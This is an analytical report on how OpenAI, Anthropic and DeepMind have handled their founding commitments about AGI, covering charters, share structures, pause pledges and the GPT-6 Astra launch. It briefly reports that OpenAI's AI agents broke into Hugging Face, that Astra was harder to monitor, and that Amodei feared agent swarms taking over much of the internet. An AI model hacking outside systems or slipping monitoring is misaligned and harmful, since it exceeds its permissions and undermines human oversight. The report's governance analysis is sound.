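*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles that guide OpenAI's work. It came out on April 26, 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause. The mission is the same as in the Charter, but much of the rest is different.

| Subject | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist, if it is value-aligned and safety-conscious | No promise to stop or assist; expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
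| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Give general AI to as many people as possible, and make key decisions democratically |
| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and get others to adopt it | Technical research, gradual release and defenses across society |
| Whom OpenAI serves | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No mention of a fiduciary duty |
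| Changing the principles | No procedure | Expects to update them, and promises to explain changes |

The closest thing to the old promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise in one respect, since it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is much weaker, because Altman states only an expectation, sets no threshold and makes no commitment to stop competing.

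Altman defends flexibility partly by pointing to OpenAI's own mistakes. In 2019 the company worried about releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and he now calls that worry misplaced. But it led OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from each one, which he considers among its most important discoveries. If OpenAI had permanently committed to acting on its 2019 fears, it might have learned less. He also expects that OpenAI may one day have to give users less freedom to make society more resilient, and fixed principles could make that harder.

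Desmarais also quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the only solution is to share the technology widely, so that no one has the ring. That argument weighs against helping a rival, because if OpenAI gave its researchers and computers to the leading lab, it would help that lab become the single most powerful one. The Charter's commitments to assist a leader and to prevent undue concentration of power are in tension for the same reason. In a field with several strong companies, common safety rules might well do more good than one company's withdrawal.

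In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training and testing after its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and Astra appeared to be approaching a critical level of hacking ability. The Charter's promise would not have required this pause, which had nothing to do with a rival. OpenAI alone decided how long the pause should last, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28.

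Adaptable principles are a problem here because a promise to stop competing matters only when the company has a lot to lose by stopping, and the people who would lose are also the ones who can change the promise. The argument for flexibility would be more convincing if Altman had named the stop-and-assist commitment and explained what OpenAI had learned since 2018 that made it a bad idea.

### Is the promise still in force?

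Desmarais's reading of the omission, that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", goes further than the document. *Our principles* doesn't mention the Charter or say that it replaces anything. In it, Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI meant to drop the commitment that day, it broke this new promise immediately by giving no explanation.

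The restructuring agreements also suggest that OpenAI has not silently repealed the promise. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this obliges the company only to publish the Charter, not to follow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) uses stronger wording, listing the company's use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the state secured before it agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted stop-and-assist among the commitments that had survived.

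OpenAI can't end its agreement with California without the state's written consent. It may have more freedom to edit the Charter, because the requirement to give notice of a change of mission doesn't cover it. The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't make clear whether the wording there has to stay as it was in October 2025.

OpenAI's later statements suggest that it now works from the newer principles. OpenAI (2026) said in its June 2026 public policy agenda that the five principles from April guide its work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition, from a commercial perspective, drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also proposed shared safety standards. These statements don't contradict the old promise outright, since a company can favor competition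 in general and still promise to leave one particular race.

The commitment is still formally in place, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed, withdrawn or explained it. The campaign Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm the commitment in its first yearly report on the mission. OpenAI had not published that report when the campaign wrote in September.

The promise may also carry less legal weight than it once did. Before the restructuring, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the for-profit company's operating agreement gave the mission and the Charter's principles precedence "over any obligation to generate a profit". The new company's directors must set profit aside only on questions of safety and security, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase. If the choice to stop competing and help a rival counts as a safety question,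 the directors must ignore what investors would lose, but if it counts as a business decision, they must weigh that loss against the mission.

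## What changed when OpenAI said the AGI era had begun?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Eight years after OpenAI published its Charter, one of its leaders was saying that AGI had more or less arrived. OpenAI's legal duties, directors and mission stayed the same.

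### What Brockman and Altman said

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes Brockman as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people could reasonably call Astra the first AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

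A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Journalists interpreted OpenAI's position differently. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, which fits Brockman's answer better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with bold claims about the model but doesn't call it AGI. Brockman had given a personal opinion at a company event, so OpenAI got the publicity without its board having to decide whether AGI had been reached or defend a test for it.

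Shortly before OpenAI said the AGI era had begun, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast and said that declaring it would have no significance, although he also thought it was "sort of" here or "close, at least" (Information Age). He had been moving away from the word for at least a year, telling CNBC in the summer of 2025 that it was "not a super-useful term" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

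Yet Altman kept making forecasts about AGI. According to 龙玥's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he thought in July 2026 that it was very near. In August, he forecast an internal AGI by the end of the year in Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), published by *Time*. Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) reported the same forecast, along with the claim that Astra already had the ability of an AI research intern. So Altman seems to have known what Astra could do and still put AGI months away, about a week before Brockman said it had arrived.

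They may have had different thresholds in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition, test or standard of evidence. Neither did Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who announced a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman offered an explanation for the vagueness in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI's founders had expected AGI to come at a moment everyone would recognize, and "it hasn't played out like that at all". This is plausible, because AI systems have not gained human abilities in the order people do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If AI systems gain abilities this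 unevenly, any date for AGI will be somewhat arbitrary.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to use the phrase, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but said it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to achieve it to keep raising money. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also connects the phrase with the planned share sale, but grants that Brockman may well be right. Whether he is right doesn't depend on his motive, and there is some evidence on the question.

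### Can Astra outperform people at most economically valuable work?

OpenAI's case for Astra relied heavily on its ability to operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. Astra was faster and more reliable, but it still failed fairly often.

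Brockman also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system explores an unfamiliar game-like environment and must work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for running the test and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The surrounding software can greatly affect scores. A month earlier, Nvidia had reported 100% on the public version of the test by building an elaborate system around existing models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Solving unfamiliar puzzles is evidence of intelligence, but it is rarely paid work.

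GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, is closer to its own definition of AGI. Experienced professionals compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left GDPval out. That was an odd omission when announcing the start of the AGI era, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly on the test.

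Better evidence about paid work came in November. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as animations, architectural designs and data analyses. Each agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2.

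Astra therefore fell short of the professional on about four projects in five. That is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at "most" work, particularly since the index counts a tie as a success. But the score could understate Astra's economic value. An agent that does nine-tenths of a project well and spoils the rest gets no credit, although a freelancer could finish the job in an hour. The index also ignores price, and many clients would accept a slightly worse animation for a few dollars. And it covers a narrow range of work, leaving out jobs that depend on talking to clients or working in a team.

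Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work instead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff graded six models by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of the September model, averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the standard on any task. The percentages are grades, like those on an essay, so they don't mean GPT-6.2 Astra could do 65% of an employee's job.

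In Epoch's study, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. But the study covers a few tasks at one demanding research organization, and a model could fail there while doing most bookkeeping well. The result also depends on which human the models are compared with. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but no model met Epoch's standard for its own staff.

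Both studies leave out physical work, which may matter more than any score. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. If the Charter's definition covers nursing, cooking and construction, a system that only operates computers could outperform people at every remote job and still not reach "most", whether one counts jobs or wages. It might reach "most" if one counted tasks, since jobs such as nursing also include paperwork.

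So the evidence is against Brockman under the Charter's definition. Astra has a better claim under OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", because of its results in mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She doubts anyone can settle this until the definition is stable enough to measure.

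### What the announcement left alone

| Area | What changed around the launch | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Nothing OpenAI has disclosed | The restructuring agreements, which already applied; voluntary government review |
| Governance | No formal finding by the board | The Foundation's power to appoint and replace directors |
| Release policy | A staged release, limits on hacking ability, more monitoring | OpenAI's power to decide when to release a model |
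| Stated mission | No new wording | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Brockman's remark had no effect on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because the companies had already removed the AGI clause. Amazon's investment has an undisclosed milestone, but nobody has reported that Astra triggered a payment from Amazon.

Governments had not given the term "AGI" any legal force either. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release under a voluntary arrangement with unpublished terms. Brockman called it "a very good partnership" but would not tell Forlini how the process worked. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the arrangement expressly does not amount to government clearance, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

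OpenAI changed how it released Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of its statement about AGI. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and specifies precautions for each. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add tests and safeguards, especially after the Hugging Face incident in July. It gave Astra first to selected organizations and blocked the most advanced hacking tasks.

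All of this was under way before Brockman mentioned the AGI era, and OpenAI would presumably have done the same if he hadn't. The release was affected by a threshold that described a particular ability and came with a list of precautions, but not by AGI, which had neither. Still, the threshold didn't delay Astra for long. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and called the decline serious, but went ahead anyway. Within a week or so, it was also planning less restrictive safeguards, Information Age reported.

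Altman spoke of a slower pace. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) quotes his prediction, made the week of the launch, that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He thought companies might have to time releases by their progress on safety. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 15 that he said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He was talking about the risks of stronger models and did not present this as a duty that began with AGI.

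### From AGI to superintelligence and automated research

OpenAI's leaders had been talking for some time about what came after AGI. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence (Longterm Wiki). Fast Company Middle East noted that superintelligence would take much larger server clusters and more money for electricity. In December, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that he believed the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade.

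One way to get there is to have AI do the research. In October 2025, Altman announced two internal targets: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Astra already had an intern's ability in August, OpenAI met the first target about a month early, by its own judgment. Earlier models also played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, which was a first for OpenAI. Siegler, who found Brockman's announcement flippant, thinks this work could matter far more than any declaration of AGI, because AI that improves AI might speed up all later progress. The weaknesses Epoch found in November, such as settling for a first attempt, suggest that there is still a large gap between an intern and a researcher.

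OpenAI's leaders have also given more attention to access. Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI wanted to sell the best, most abundant and most cost-effective intelligence and let others build on it. In another interview that month, according to 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), he warned of "AI authoritarianism", in which a small group of people or companies controls the technology. He made a version of that argument again in October, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). He also discussed personal AI agents and the unsolved problem of safely confining models more capable than people.

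Altman may consider AGI an irrelevant term, but his company still uses it. In mid-September, Brockman told the investment firm a16z that humanity had entered the AGI era, according to IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026). Earlier in the year, gentic.news reported that OpenAI had renamed its product organization "AGI Deployment".

### A new goal, a new name or the rest of the old mission?

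Sociologists would call it goal succession if OpenAI had taken up superintelligence because it had achieved AGI or because AGI had stopped mattering. The timing doesn't fit that definition well, because OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, and Altman announced the turn toward building it 20 months before Astra's release. The early start alone doesn't rule out succession, since the polio foundation also began planning its future before it knew whether the vaccine worked. But the foundation then had to find different diseases, new research and new reasons for people to give, whereas OpenAI is still training larger models in larger data centers and selling them to much the same customers.

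For the technical work, superintelligence looks mostly like a new name for the same aim. Altman more or less said so on the Sources podcast, where he described a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" and played down the question of whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The idea of a ramp was already present in the five-level scale of AI progress that OpenAI gave Bloomberg in July 2024, which, according to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, ran from chatbots to systems able to do the work of a whole organization.

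The new name still matters because the Charter's promises concern AGI. A company that sees progress as gradual has no particular day on which to ask whether it must now keep those promises, and OpenAI has not said whether they carry over to superintelligence. OpenAI can also measure progress toward the automated researcher far more easily than it can measure benefit to humanity. The researcher is a means of building better AI, but if Warner and Havens's argument about intangible goals applies here, it could become an end in itself.

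Access and prosperity are much more plausible as the second half of the original mission, which always concerned who would benefit. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had thought about the distribution of benefits from the beginning, and he called its mission "invariant". As an example of how OpenAI chooses between projects, he said it canceled Sora, its video generator, because it could not prioritize entertainment while computing power was so scarce. Altman was more specific in July, saying that coding agents mattered more. The decision shows discipline about priorities, but coding agents are also among the things businesses pay for most readily, so it would have made sense even without the mission.

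The plans for Astra's release are similarly ambiguous. Selected organizations got it first, followed by paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers, and the plans did not include free users. OpenAI had a decent reason, since Astra is very large and the company needed time to add computing capacity. Still, in September the benefits of its most capable model went to those who could pay. OpenAI could show that broad access is more than a sales strategy by giving its best model to people who can't pay while paying customers are still waiting for the same computing capacity.

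## What do the missions of Anthropic and other labs require once powerful AI exists?

Anthropic avoided OpenAI's trouble with the term "AGI" by leaving the term out of its legal purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "Powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that Powerful AI was likely to arrive if AI kept improving with added computing power for another year or two, but he made no promise tied to its arrival.

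The S-1, Anthropic's share-offering document of October 26, 2026, is the best guide to what binds the company. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its earlier range, and trading began on November 19. In *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, Ingram (2026) calls the offering the largest in history.

### A legal purpose without a milestone

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the good of humanity. Neither that purpose nor the share terms at the front of its S-1 depend on reaching AGI, Powerful AI or any other level of ability. Its directors would therefore have the same duties after the company built powerful AI.

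Those duties would allow the directors to stop developing stronger models. If they concluded that nobody could develop one responsibly, Anthropic could keep maintaining its existing models and still be pursuing its purpose, even if shareholders lost money. But the directors could also conclude that a careful company should build the next model before a careless one did. Both decisions fit the word "responsible", and the purpose includes no test for choosing between them.

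Anthropic's milestones outside its stated purpose concern money and time. The company designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to gain board seats as time passed or as the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its contracts with big suppliers also contain milestones. They tie funding from Google and Amazon to chip deliveries and Anthropic's revenue, and Google can make $30 billion depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). None of these milestones requires a definition of AGI, so Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's quarrel with Microsoft. But the contracts give managers a reason to increase revenue by certain dates, while the company's purpose sets no date for reviewing whether they should keep building.

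Anthropic's yearly report on its purpose is the nearest thing to such a review. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the company's second goal as "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law", which no company can achieve alone. The trust adds a closing commentary, so people without a financial stake can respond publicly to the company's self-assessment.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

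Anthropic's founders thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the company, explains that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to address this. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but the LTBT is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve an aim. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

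The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The founders hold another special share, created for the public offering, that lets them outvote everyone else on most other matters. The terms below come from the S-1 and two articles on it, by Rijo and by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

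| Share class | Main holders | Votes | What can end or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Nothing; it doesn't convert |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company |
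| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No expiration date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | An employee who joins a rival loses it |

Class F carries no right to profits. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg points out that Class F would preserve their say even if they gave away 98%. This protects the company from investors who want it to move faster. It also means the founders could keep control after the share price had stopped mattering much to them personally, so a fall in the price might not restrain them. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote Class F, its votes follow the public's.

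The trust's power is real but indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and if they dislike a decision, they can replace the directors who allowed it. That works well for a slow disagreement about the company's direction, but it would work badly for a decision about whether to train a particular model next week, unless the directors already shared the trustees' concerns.

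An empty seat can weaken the trust further. In early October, before the share sale, the trust could choose four of seven directors but had filled only three of those seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could have voted together against him and lost.

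The trustees' backgrounds also matter, because the trustees would have to recognize a dangerous decision. At the time of the S-1, they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fairly describes the trustees' careers, but they can hire experts, and people from outside the field may be less inclined to assume that the next model has to be built.

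### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Doubts about the trust's independence began before the share sale. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers described this provision as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly, but critics worried that investors might use it even when the trustees were doing their job well.

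In Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust, and the only procedure for converting the trust's shares required the trust's consent. He concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time. Anthropic has since filed that agreement publicly with its S-1, along with one governing the founders' company.

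Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. No override decided by general shareholder votes can pass without the founders, because everyone else combined has only 49.9% of the votes. Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes. The fear that big investors would abolish the trust to protect their money is therefore much weaker than it was, but the founders, who created the trust, could now abolish it with the employees.

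That is an improvement if one trusts the founders more than the investors. The employees could also be a useful check, since many joined because of the mission and would have to agree before the body that protects it could be weakened. But they also hold valuable stock, so if the trust tried to halt a profitable model, founders who wanted to continue would be asking employees to vote for something that would make the employees richer.

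Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. If he is right, and Amodei's forecast is too, the trust would have the most power years after powerful AI arrived, and the company would have decided how to build that AI while the founders were still in charge.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

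Anthropic's S-1 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, singled out from the more usual warnings to investors. Companies rarely tell people buying their shares that their product might help cause a disaster on that scale. But a warning doesn't commit the company to do anything, and lawyers include such warnings partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't told.

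Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop" on recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build a more capable model, which then helps build the next. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, except for letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

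Six weeks before the filing, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He said two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

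Under his plan, each leading lab would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to include authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but made the other two depend on other parties.

The essay and the S-1 are consistent if Amodei believes that self-improving AI is dangerous, that a law should restrict it, and that Anthropic should keep pursuing it until there is such a law. Many people take a similar view of taxes, supporting an increase but not paying extra until the law requires it. That view is harder to hold about a risk of catastrophe, since every lab could reason the same way and none would slow down first. The S-1 deserves more weight than the essay as evidence of the company's operative goals on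 this point, because a company can be sued for misleading investors about its plans.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous. The policy's safety levels were modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model's abilities advanced faster than the protections required at its level, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until those protections were in place. The only large exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe.

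In October 2024, Anthropic made pausing training more of a last resort. If it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, it could use temporary ones that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it would halt training only if those weren't good enough. It also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without adequate protections, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the total danger. It said a year of using the policy had shown that parts of it were too rigid. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed its third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders.

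The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It explained that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not passed the laws it had hoped for, and some protections at the highest levels were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

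The argument about competitors has some force, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. A promise to pause was valuable because it would apply even when pausing put the company at a disadvantage. Since then, the company had learned that its example had not produced binding rules for everyone. The argument about testing is stronger. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, a strict rule gives the staff who run the tests a strong reason to find that it hasn't.

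The main criticism was that the new policy might never force a decision. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic replaced the old rule partly with regular public reports on risk. These give outsiders more to examine, but a company can publish an alarming report and continue as before.

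Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and has kept revising it. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the third new version in ten weeks. Anthropic publishes each version with its changes marked, which is considerably more open than OpenAI has been about its Charter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes that include new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, but not a restored promise to pause. The threshold for automated research is the closest thing in the policy to a milestone for Powerful AI, and Anthropic revised it around the time when, by Amodei's account, AI began to speed up its own development. In November, just before the share sale, Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk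 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Alongside the policy, the company keeps a list of safety goals with target dates. One was to build an internal system for attacking its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it paid to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and declared it complete in October 2026. The goal included a test, which was to compare the system's results with the outsiders', and the company archived the original wording. Although Anthropic judged the result itself, the goal is specific enough for people to argue usefully about whether it was met, unlike "long-term benefit".

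### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve the models' alignment and make them harder to steal, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new frontier models.

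Anthropic slowed down alone nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause and about a month after telling investors that pacing had to be industry-wide. Amodei said no incident had triggered the decision. This is decent evidence that the founders are willing to act on their stated mission without a rule that forces them to. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if that required a large sacrifice. They couldn't have been sure the shares would rise, but the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, and six weeks is a short time to give up.

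Amodei proposed a law that would make labs wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The difference roughly indicates how much less delay the company is willing to accept alone than if every lab had to wait.

Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the only condition he gives there for ending development, and it depends entirely on what he and his colleagues believe. He doesn't say what evidence would change their minds or who else would have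 to agree. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei also wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying for those faults, but current models can. This is a good argument about when to slow down, and it would support a strong commitment now. But Anthropic had such a commitment in 2023, when by this reasoning it was least useful, and withdrew it in 2026, the year Amodei decided that more time had become valuable.

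Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks the more basic question of whether the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A general slowdown could help preserve that lead. That gives other labs a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Amodei has at least asked for legislation, so the decision would not be his.

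### DeepMind's attempts to keep control of AGI

DeepMind tried to settle the question of control before any of these companies existed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, planning to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and the founders reportedly also got a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes.

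According to a 2019 investigation by *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, the sale came with a further agreement that the ethics board, not Google's management, would control any AGI DeepMind built. This was probably the first contract to specify what would happen to AGI when it arrived, several years before OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. It also went further than OpenAI's AGI clause, which kept the technology from a business partner, because DeepMind's founders had apparently persuaded an owner to give up control of something it had paid for.

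Google never published the board's membership, and DeepMind said little about what the board did. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it met often, had a definition of AGI or could enforce its rights against Google, which funded DeepMind. An unpublished agreement may still be binding, but the public won't know to object if the parties quietly drop it.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, which suggests they doubted that the arrangement was enough. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a form used by nonprofit groups, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off more than £1 billion of its debts. Selznick's account of the TVA fits fairly well here, except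 that DeepMind gave up its independence in a single transaction at the start, then spent years trying to recover some of it.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which now develops the Gemini models at the center of Google's business. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. These changes make it hard to imagine the ethics board taking Google's most valuable technology away from the company, though they don't prove that the AGI agreement has lapsed.

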